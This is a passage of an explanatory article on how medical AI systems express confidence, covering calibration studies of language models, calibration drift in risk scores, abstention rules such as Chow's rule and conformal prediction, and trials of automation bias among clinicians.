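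They also tested a combined score, which multiplies the share of answers that favour a diagnosis by the average confidence stated with them. If 12 of 20 answers are A, with an average confidence of 80 per cent, A scores 0.60 × 80 = 48. The combined score had the highest AUROC for three of the four models and an ECE of 0.098 for GPT-5. But the researchers devised the score on the same 94 cases they used to test it. A product of two fractions also can never exceed either of them, so the score will lower any model's confidence, which improves calibration whenever the model is overconfident.

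GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer once, and 20 answers took 29 minutes, which is too slow for a patient who may be about to collapse. About ten repetitions gave stable results. A hospital could run them in parallel but would still have to pay for all of them.

The more serious weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever, which might mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. Flu is so common in the training data that the model answers "flu" nearly every time, and the agreement looks like certainty. The wording of a request can also raise this kind of confidence. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, adding solved examples to the request raised the models' average entropy-based confidence by about 14 per cent, and adding an epilepsy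 specialist's reasoning raised it by 21 per cent. A score of 0.8 may therefore mean something different under different instructions.

### Which method works best

Ren and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 27 methods and 583 cases. Their two models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, are now old, however. They turned exam questions and patient data into consultations or reports and revealed the information in stages, from 1 per cent of the case to all of it. At each stage the model had to name a diagnosis without a list to choose from.

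Stated confidence followed accuracy most consistently. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to state its confidence as a number, its average confidence rose with its accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all three sets of cases. Each correlation rests on only six points, one for each amount of information. These correlations show that the model became more confident as the record became fuller, as it should, but not that it was less confident when it was wrong than when it was right on equally full records.

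No method was best at that second task on every dataset. Stated confidence did best on the two sets of consultations, and agreement did best on cases from licensing exams. One measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.77 on the exam cases with Llama 3.1 and 0.50, no better than chance, on simulated consultations. Token probabilities may therefore have done well in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues largely because a single letter could answer the questions. Before using any of these scores, a hospital has to test the method on the kind of question its physicians will ask, with the model and instructions they will use.

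### Early and final diagnoses

Physicians most need help with uncertainty early in a case, when several diseases could explain the symptoms. At this stage they draw up a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the diseases still worth considering, and choose tests to narrow it down. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (JAMA Network Open, April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on this process, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each model worked through 29 written cases from a medical manual, with questions on the differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis and treatment.

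All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time when they had all the relevant information, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. But they often failed more than 80 per cent of the questions on differential diagnosis. The scoring explains part of this contrast, because a model failed a question unless it chose every correct option and no incorrect one, which is harder with a list of diseases than with a single diagnosis. The gap was smaller, about 21 points, on the study's accuracy scale, where the models averaged between 81 and 90 per cent overall.

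Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on a single answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rates do not establish this, because a model would fail for listing too many diseases as well as too few, and no clinicians took the test for comparison. The researchers also switched off web search and the optional settings that let some models reason at length before answering, so physicians who use those features may get better results. The study still shows that a model's record on final diagnoses overstates how well it will do with an incomplete case. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports a similar gap on a prenatal diagnosis exam. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat physicians at recalling facts, but on questions about patients' cases the best model scored up to 25 points below a chief physician.

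Rao and colleagues did not measure confidence, so nobody can tell from their results whether the models were less confident in their wrong answers. If a model's confidence does not fall when its accuracy does, as happened with the ultrasound cases, its confidence scores will be most misleading at the start of a consultation, when it is least accurate.

### Fabricated details in the record

Even a complete record can contain errors. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases and planted one invented detail in each, such as a nonexistent laboratory test, physical sign or disease. After physicians checked the cases, the researchers gave them to six models and counted how often a model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

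The rate ranged from 50 to 82 per cent, depending on the model and the instructions. A warning in the instructions reduced the average from 66 to 44 per cent, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, from 53 to 23 per cent. Setting the models to choose the most probable token every time made no significant difference to the rate. That setting removes nearly all the variation between repeated answers, so a model can give almost the same answer every time about a made-up disease.

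The same group later repeated the test with GPT-5. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without a warning, GPT-5 adopted the invented detail in 65 per cent of runs, more often than GPT-4o. With a warning, the rate fell to under 8 per cent, so the earlier conclusion that warnings help only moderately does not hold for this model.

Medical records sometimes contain false statements, and AI models can repeat them. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study of nine models, with more than a million prompts, in which models repeated false medical claims that researchers had inserted into realistic hospital notes. A confidence score is little help to a physician who doubts an entry in a record if the score was calculated as though that entry were true.

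### Models that check for missing evidence

Some researchers have tried to make a model's confidence depend on the evidence in the record. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained a model called ConfiDx to recognise when a record does not support a firm diagnosis. They took notes from a Boston hospital, removed the diagnosis from each and compared the rest with the official criteria for the disease. They labelled a note uncertain if it did not meet the criteria, and about half did not. One note pointed to acute liver failure, but the criteria require no history of cirrhosis and the note did not meet that condition, so a sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis was still possible.

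The four versions of ConfiDx were each built by training an openly available model. Before the training, the best of these models scored 6 per cent at recognising uncertain cases. Afterwards, they scored between 59 and 66 per cent. They averaged 47 per cent on diseases that were not in the training data and 50 per cent on notes from a hospital system in Minnesota, so some of the skill carried over.

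The comparison with larger commercial models is much weaker evidence. On 20 published case reports, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 45 and 65 per cent, while ConfiDx scored between 80 and 90. With only 20 reports, each one changes a score by five percentage points, and most of those models now have newer versions. ConfiDx also scored highest on 15 further reports, but nobody has compared it with the newest models on a large set of notes.

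Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The value of doubt*, a commentary on the work, that such training makes language models more useful in the clinic. However, ConfiDx is better at recognising uncertainty than at resolving it. It named the correct disease in fewer than 30 per cent of the cases with unfamiliar diseases. In a test on 200 of those cases, medical experts working alone outperformed it at diagnosis and at recognising and explaining uncertainty, although they recognised uncertainty better with its help. ConfiDx also labels a diagnosis as uncertain without giving its probability, so a physician still does not know whether that probability is above the treatment threshold.

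Ren and colleagues' own method, MedConf, produces a confidence score by looking up the symptoms of the proposed disease in medical references and marking each one as present in the patient's account, missing from it or in conflict with it. For a patient who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gives appendicitis only 30 out of 100 because several decisive symptoms are missing. On simulated consultations with Llama 3.1, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods.

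Another approach is to have the model ask for missing information. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes BODHI, a framework that raised the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8 per cent to 97 per cent. Its developers have tested it only on written cases.

### Risk scores and calibration drift

Hospitals have used risk scores for much longer than language models, and the best-known failure concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose records software many US hospitals use, supplied a model that estimated each inpatient's risk of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported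 an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63, along with poor calibration. The model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays and still missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis. Of the stays it flagged, 88 per cent did not involve sepsis.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore do not describe the version a hospital runs today. Another hospital's figures do not describe it either, because local training gives each hospital a slightly different model.

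A model that is well calibrated for its hospital at first can become less so over time, which researchers call *calibration drift*. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues followed models for predicting kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals for nine years. The models increasingly overestimated the risk, but they ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would not have noticed the problem.

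Drift can occur when the mix of patients changes, as in an outbreak of a new virus, or when a laboratory replaces a test. It can also occur when treatment improves, so that fewer patients with the same findings come to harm. The model itself can cause drift too. Suppose it gives 200 patients a 40 per cent risk of sepsis, and 80 of them would develop it without help. If the alerts prompt early treatment that prevents half of these cases, only 40 patients, or 20 per cent, develop sepsis. The model then appears to overestimate risk because its alerts prevented cases. If the hospital lowers the score to 20 per cent and the alerts stop, the sepsis rate may rise again.

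A language model's calibration can change overnight when a company replaces one version with another. GPT-5 was better calibrated than GPT-4o, so a hospital that had learned how far to discount the older model's confidence would have discounted the newer one's too heavily. Boie and colleagues warn that further training can shift a model's calibration, and recommend regular re-evaluation.

### Differences between patient groups

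*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays and includes GPT-5.4, a newer model than those in the June studies. The models' confidence varied with the race or ethnicity the researchers gave for the patient. Claude's was higher for every non-White group, GPT-5.4's rose most for Hispanic patients, and Gemini's shifted mainly for Black patients. If the confidence changes while the X-ray and the diagnosis stay the same, at least one of the two confidence figures must be wrong.

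Recommendations can shift in the same way. Omar and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, using 32 different descriptions of the patient's social background while keeping the medical facts constant. The model assigned several marginalised groups greater urgency but less advanced testing. For several of the LGBTQIA+ descriptions, it recommended a mental-health assessment in every case, which was worse than the older GPT-4o's rate of 41 to 73 per cent for comparable groups.

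Rao and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between male and female patients. Failures were most common in cases about young and middle-aged adults, but there were only 29 cases, and the age groups also differed in their diseases.

None of these studies measured whether a language model's confidence score of 80 per cent is equally reliable for men and women or for different ethnic groups. Measuring this takes many more cases than most of them had. To check a score of 80 per cent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, a hospital needs about 250 patients with that score in each group.

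## Does it help when a system says it does not know?

A system can withhold its output on a case that it is likely to get wrong and leave the decision to a physician. Researchers call this *abstention*, *selective prediction* or *deferral*. It is appealing because a wrong answer cannot mislead anyone who never sees it. Whether patients benefit depends on which cases the system leaves to physicians and how well physicians decide them.

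### Chow's rule

The simplest rule for abstention compares the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of no answer. Let a correct answer cost nothing and an error cost 1. Suppose that withholding an answer costs 0.1, a tenth of an error, because a radiologist then has to spend time on the scan. If the system's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected cost of giving it is 1 − *p*. The system should therefore answer only when

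1 − *p* < 0.1, or *p* > 0.9

If withholding an answer is a tenth as bad as making an error, a system following *Chow's rule* withholds when its confidence is below 90 per cent. Among 100 patients with a confidence of 85 per cent, answering produces about 15 errors, while withholding is as bad as 10 errors. At 95 per cent, answering produces only about 5. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of methods for withholding answers, traces the rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

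The rule doesn't require an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a penalty of 0.2 for withholding an answer, which puts the cut-off at 80 per cent. The decision is then the same whether the true probability is 88 or 96 per cent. But a system that is overconfident around the cut-off will answer when it shouldn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence on ultrasound cases averaged about 83 per cent, but half its answers were wrong, and it would probably still have given many of those wrong answers under this rule.

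Some medical errors are also worse than others. Suppose, as for the woman with chest pain, that missing a clot is nine times as harmful as treating a patient who has none. Score the harm of needless treatment as 1, a missed clot as 9 and withholding an answer as 0.5. At a risk *r*, the answer "clot" has an expected harm of 1 − *r*, and "no clot" has an expected harm of 9*r*. The system should report a clot above 50 per cent, report no clot below about 5.6 per cent, and withhold its answer in between. With a plain cut-off of 90 per cent confidence, it would instead tell a patient with an 8 per cent risk that she has no clot, because its confidence in that answer is 92 per cent. The expected harm of that answer is 0.72, which is worse than the 0.5 for withholding it.

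Abstention can make a system less accurate on the outputs it still gives. Suppose a model is correct for 90 of 100 patients and withholds 20 of its outputs. If 19 of those 20 were correct, only 71 of the remaining 80 are, and accuracy falls from 90 to about 89 per cent. Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, found this kind of failure in models that identify the conditions of intensive-care patients. The models often assigned low confidence to correct outputs and high confidence to wrong ones, particularly for conditions that were rare in the data, and the problem was not visible in the usual summary measures. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites other studies in which medical models rarely abstained when it mattered clinically, and a model's accuracy was almost no guide to how well it abstained.

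### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to withholding an answer, but the physician who takes over the case can also be wrong. If physicians diagnose only 60 per cent of a certain kind of case correctly, a system that is right 70 per cent of the time should answer, even though its confidence is low. But a system with 92 per cent confidence should leave the case to physicians if they get that kind right 98 per cent of the time.

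*Learning to defer* takes this into account. Developers collect past cases with the AI's output, a physician's reading and the correct diagnosis. They then train a second model, the *rejector*, to predict whether the AI or the physician is more likely to be right about a new case. An early medical example was CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023. It used such records to find the range of AI scores in which a clinician's reading was more reliable than the AI's.

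*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested the method on 324 chest X-rays for 14 possible findings, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs. Up to ten radiologists had read each image, both with and without an AI's help. The AI alone was right 92.0 per cent of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9 per cent, and the radiologists with the AI's help 92.3 per cent. A rejector that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was right 92.0 per cent of the time, the same as the AI alone.

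The researchers then gave the rejector a third option of sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's output. Accuracy rose to as much as 97.5 per cent, and the system sent 38 per cent of cases to a radiologist. The rejector did just as well when its only input was the name of the finding, so it had apparently learned which option to choose for each type of finding, such as fractures or fluid, rather than which individual patients were difficult.

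No radiologist worked with this system. Sun and colleagues combined existing readings, and because different radiologists had read different images, they pooled the radiologists into a single imaginary reader. On two larger collections of X-rays, choosing between the AI and an unaided reader did beat either one alone, and the third option again improved the result. But for those collections, they had to simulate both the AI's answers and the AI-assisted readings.

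### Conformal prediction

A system can list every diagnosis it cannot reasonably exclude, instead of giving one answer or none. *Split conformal prediction* makes such lists with a chosen error rate. For a target of 10 per cent, it works as follows.

1. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose records played no part in training the model.
2. It gives each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. A patient whose true diagnosis the model thought 95 per cent likely scores 0.05, and one whose diagnosis it thought 10 per cent likely scores 0.90.
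3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because 90 is 0.9 × (99 + 1). Suppose this score is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.85. In other words, it lists each diagnosis with a probability of at least 15 per cent.

If the model gives a new patient 55 per cent for embolism, 25 for pneumonia, 12 for heart failure and 8 for a strained muscle, the list contains embolism and pneumonia. If it gives another patient 97 per cent for embolism, the list contains only embolism. A hospital can have the system answer when the list has one entry, and abstain and pass the list to a physician when it has more.

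The method relies on the new patient coming from the same population as the other 99, so that her score is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th. The list omits her true diagnosis only if her score is above the cut-off, which means it is in one of the last ten places, and the chance of that is 10 in 100. This holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists.

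This guarantee is an average over all patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have scarred lungs, and the list includes the correct diagnosis for 72 per cent of them and 92 per cent of the other 900. It omits the correct diagnosis for 28 patients in the first group and 72 in the second, so the overall rate is 90 per cent and the guarantee holds. But the error rate for patients with scarred lungs is 28 per cent, three and a half times the rate for the others. The hospital could calculate a separate cut-off for that group, but only if it knows that the group matters and has enough past patients from it. With fewer than nine, a target error rate of 10 per cent leaves every possible diagnosis on the list.

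The 90 per cent guarantee is an average over all lists, so a list with only one diagnosis may be right less often. If half of all lists have one entry and 84 per cent of those are right, while 96 per cent of the longer ones include the correct diagnosis, the average is still 90. The guarantee is also an average over possible choices of the 99 patients used for calibration. A hospital that happens to pick easy cases will get lists that are too short, and with 99 patients the true rate usually lies between 83 and 95 per cent. If the hospital's patients change, the argument about ranks no longer applies.

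### A test with 259 clinicians

Researchers usually evaluate abstention by simulation. They combine the AI's answers for the cases where it gives one with physicians' unaided answers for the cases where it abstains, and count the errors. This assumes that physicians who know a system has abstained will decide as they would have without it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. About three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the others were nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

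The cases came from the records of patients with acute respiratory failure, which in this study meant severe shortness of breath that needed hospital care. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians estimated how likely each disease was and decided whether to treat it, using antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

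Each clinician first assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more meant that the disease was likely. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the system replaced the scores that were likely to mislead with the message "the model defers to you", but still showed its scores for the patient's other diseases.

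The main results concern the 28 of 135 predictions that the system was set to withhold. On average, these were right 10 per cent of the time. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cases without AI.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50%* | 55% |
| Treated without having the disease | 40% | 55%* | 41% |
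| Untreated despite having the disease | 31% | 41%* | 42%* |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to treat some patients needlessly and leave others untreated, an instance of automation bias. When the system withheld those predictions, needless treatment fell to its level without AI, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians omitted 31 when they worked without AI and 42 when the system withheld its prediction. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating these patients may do more harm than overtreating them.

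Diagnostic accuracy recovered more fully when the system withheld its wrong predictions. Clinicians were right 63 per cent of the time without AI, 53 per cent when they saw those predictions and 62 per cent when the system withheld them. Missed diagnoses rose from 39 per cent without AI to 46 per cent with abstention, but this difference was not statistically significant. *OmniMed-Jev* cites the study as showing that abstention increases both missed diagnoses and missed treatments, but only the evidence on treatments is firm.

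The gap between 55 and 62 per cent in correct treatment was also not statistically significant. But the 95 per cent interval around the 55 runs from 40 to 69, so the study could easily have missed a real loss. The reported tests compare each kind of AI with no AI, not with the other kind, so the improvement from 50 to 55 per cent is less certain than the harm from wrong predictions. On the predictions that the system never withheld, which were right 91 per cent of the time, AI raised the share of correct treatment decisions from 76 per cent to 81 in one group and 83 in the other. Clinicians therefore still benefited from the good predictions when the system withheld others.

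Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed treatments. First, clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that the disease was absent. They had all confirmed beforehand that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but confirming this once doesn't ensure that they applied it to each case. The second explanation is *availability bias*, the tendency to judge things more likely when they come to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia may think mainly about heart failure. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the system abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17).

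Experience with AI tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30 to 43 per cent when the system abstained. Among the 78 who had, they rose only from 35 to 37 per cent. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the smaller rise.

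The study was an online survey, and a clinician responsible for a real patient might think longer or order another test. The abstention mechanism was also idealised. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so the system hid every clearly wrong prediction and very few correct ones. A real system would have to rely on its own confidence and would let some bad predictions through. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the change in missed treatments, but probably not all of it, because needless treatment did not change.

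### Silence as evidence

A system withholds predictions for some kinds of patient more often than others, so a withheld prediction is evidence about the patient. But if clinicians read it as a sign that the disease is absent, they are making the mistake of guessing what the evidence shows, and it could instead be a sign that the disease is present.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied three deferral methods to a set of chest X-rays in which about 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). When the methods deferred 10 per cent of all images, they deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of those showing a collapsed lung. The models had seen few examples of the condition and were less sure of it. If the condition was equally common in the test images, the method with the highest figure deferred only about 9 per cent of the images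 without it. By Bayes' rule, a deferral by that method raises the probability of a collapsed lung from 3 per cent to about 15 per cent, so a physician who found the deferral reassuring would be badly wrong.

An unusual mix of cases can also affect the person who receives them. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Some received a balanced mix, and others received mostly one type. Those with a lopsided mix made more mistakes on the common type, whichever type it was. The researchers suspect that a long run of identical answers made people doubt their own judgement, as students do when every answer in a multiple-choice test seems to be B. Earlier research on airport security and breast screening found a different problem, in which people overlook a target because it is rare. The experiment did not involve physicians or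 patients, but it is further evidence that people's performance can depend on the mix of cases a system sends them.

A hospital can reduce how much physicians have to guess by measuring how often patients have the disease when its system abstains, and giving physicians that figure. They could then use it as the prior probability of disease in those cases.

### Abstention and clinical stakes

A single confidence cut-off does not account for how much harm an error would do. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for withholding an answer, relative to the penalty for an error, can vary from case to case. If withholding is a tenth as harmful as an error when the choice is between two skin creams, the cut-off is 90 per cent. For a clot-dissolving drug that can cause a fatal bleed, withholding might be only a hundredth as harmful as an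 error, which makes the cut-off 99 per cent.

Under CURE-AI, a framework for hospital software by Zikos and colleagues, the system multiplies its uncertainty by the severity of the possible harm and defers to a physician if the product exceeds a safety threshold. An uncertainty of 20 per cent might be acceptable in a low-risk triage decision but lead to deferral in cancer surgery. Each hospital would set its own thresholds, which could be looser for a senior specialist than for a trainee.

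Deferral is one of five responses in the framework. The system can also request missing data, advise the physician to accept variation that no test would resolve, or recommend waiting to see how a measurement changes. If its output conflicts with a mandatory hospital protocol, it suppresses the output, or alerts a supervisor if following the protocol looks dangerous for the patient. In one invented case, a 65-year-old with diabetes arrives at the hospital confused. Instead of recommending insulin, the system gives no recommendation and asks for a blood test and the patient's glucose monitor readings.

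CURE-AI is still untested. Zikos and colleagues say they would have to revise the framework if clinicians who used it did not order fewer inappropriate tests or break fewer protocols than those using ordinary AI. Another problem is that its deferral rule depends on the system's uncertainty and the stakes, but not on whether the physician would do better, a question that learning to defer is meant to address.

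A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) makes a similar proposal with BODHI, a framework for getting models to ask for missing information. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes a module called the Epistemic Virtue Score, which a model uses to check whether its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports. If so, the system can request a test or recommend a specialist. *BODHI Framework*, the team's website, sets out four responses, depending on the model's confidence and the complexity of the case. With high confidence, the model proceeds in a routine case and keeps considering alternatives in a complex one. With low confidence, it asks for clarification or, when the stakes are high, refers the decision to a human expert.

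Arslan, Benke and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, tested the BODHI framework with two small OpenAI models, running each model five times on 200 written cases. The overall quality of GPT-4.1-mini's answers rose by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini went from never asking an appropriate clarifying question to asking one in 73.5 per cent of its answers, but their overall quality rose by only 2.2 points. It is evidently easier to get a model to ask questions than to give better advice. The team plans to introduce the framework to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts.

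Both proposals would make systems abstain most often when the stakes are high, which is also when a missed treatment does the most harm. They may avoid the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found, because a request for a particular blood test is harder to mistake for reassurance than the message "the model defers to you". Only a trial in which clinicians make the decisions can show whether the proposals avoid that problem.

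## What do physicians do when they see a confidence score?

A system can show a doubtful output with a confidence score, instead of withholding it, and let the physician decide how much weight to give it. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Experiments measure how these scores affect physicians' reliance on the system, their accuracy, and their confidence in their own judgment. These effects do not always occur together. A radiologist who sees "97 per cent" next to "no clot" may become more willing to follow the program, which may make her more or less accurate. She may also feel surer of a reading she would have given anyway.

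### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

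In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied automation bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received correct advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases.

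*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given correct advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given partly wrong advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 8 to 20. Physicians given partly wrong advice also got their first-choice diagnosis right less often, in 76.1 per cent of cases compared with 90.5 per cent.

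These averages include three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but about 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for physicians.

Automation bias may not explain the whole drop. On the three flawed cases, one group received wrong advice while the other received correct advice, so a physician who ignored the wrong advice completely could still have scored lower than one who followed the correct advice. A third group without AI would have separated the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice. The abstention study with 259 clinicians included a comparison without AI, and wrong predictions led to worse decisions than no AI.

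### The traffic-light trial

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings could reduce the harm. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with AI training to two groups. Both groups could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, and the advice on three of them contained serious errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light.

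The rating was the average confidence that three language models expressed in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration by the Lahore University of Management Sciences, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three raters was the model that had given the advice. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test questions, green if all three models were 100 per cent confident, and orange in between. If ChatGPT's accuracy were 90 per cent, for example, confidence scores of 98, 92 and 65 per cent would average 85 per cent and produce a red light.

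Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues therefore improved diagnostic reasoning on these cases, though the true gain could be quite small.

The trial cannot show which cue was responsible, because every physician saw either both or neither. The accuracy figure may have made physicians more careful with all the advice, the light may have directed their attention to the bad advice, or the cues may have worked only together. Separating these possibilities would take four groups: no cue, the accuracy figure alone, the light alone, and both. The answer matters to a hospital because an accuracy figure is very easy to display, while the light requires three models to rate every recommendation.

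It is also unclear whether the cues reduced automation bias. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases, which could hide different effects on correct and wrong advice. For instance, the cues might have raised scores by 20 points on the three cases with wrong advice and lowered them by 4.8 on the other three by making physicians doubt correct advice. In a hospital where only one recommendation in ten was wrong, those effects would lower the average score by 2.3 points.

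The cues may also have looked more useful in the study than they would be in practice, because the researchers planted the errors. A language model may detect a planted error more easily than one it would have made itself. If all three models are wrong about a disease in the same way, they may rate a wrong recommendation highly.

### Recognising wrong advice without a score

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) describes an older experiment on how well physicians can judge an AI's output without a confidence score. In it, 20 physicians at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan read 20 medical histories, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, a program that questions patients in the waiting room. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians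 also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was listed. The researchers called this "trust calibration", meaning that the physicians would adjust their trust to the program's reliability.

The question did not make the physicians more accurate. Those who had to answer it diagnosed 41.5 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 46 per cent for the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only ten physicians in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

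| | Diagnosis on the list | Diagnosis not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physician thought it was | 87 | 64 |
| Physician thought it was not | 13 | 36 |

The physicians trusted 87 per cent of the AI's good lists of diagnoses, but also 64 per cent of its bad ones. Asking them to think about whether to trust the AI gave them no new information about when it was wrong. They diagnosed correctly 54.5 per cent of the time when they judged a list correctly, and 20.8 per cent when they misjudged it. But a physician who already knows the diagnosis can check whether it is on the list, so this doesn't show that judging the AI better leads to better diagnoses.

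### How confidence affects reliance

A confidence score might provide the information that those physicians lacked. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study presented at an AI conference in 2026, with 184 members of the public and 20 logic puzzles. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw a simulated AI's answer, labeled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right half the time.

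The researchers called the AI's confidence calibrated when a right answer had a high label or a wrong answer had a low one, and miscalibrated when the labels were reversed. Calibrated advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, while miscalibrated advice raised it by only 2.

Fregosi and colleagues calculated two ratios. The first measures automation bias by comparing how often people who received wrong advice gave up a correct answer with how often they kept it. A value of 1 means that both happened equally often. The second measures what the researchers call *conservatism bias* by comparing how often people who received correct advice kept a wrong answer with how often they switched.

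| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +20 points | +2 points |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |

Misleading labels therefore did harm in both directions. The larger effect was on correct advice labeled as low confidence, which people mostly rejected. A physician may also reject a correct diagnosis shown with low confidence, a risk that warnings about overconfident AI don't cover.

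These results are weaker evidence for calibration than they seem, because Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" differently from its standard meaning. A system that is calibrated in the standard sense gets ten of every 100 answers wrong when it is 90 per cent confident, and they would count those ten as miscalibrated. In their calibrated cases, a high label always meant a right answer and a low label always meant a wrong one, so the label alone revealed whether the answer was right. The study shows that people follow confidence labels, and that they benefit when the labels are perfectly informative.

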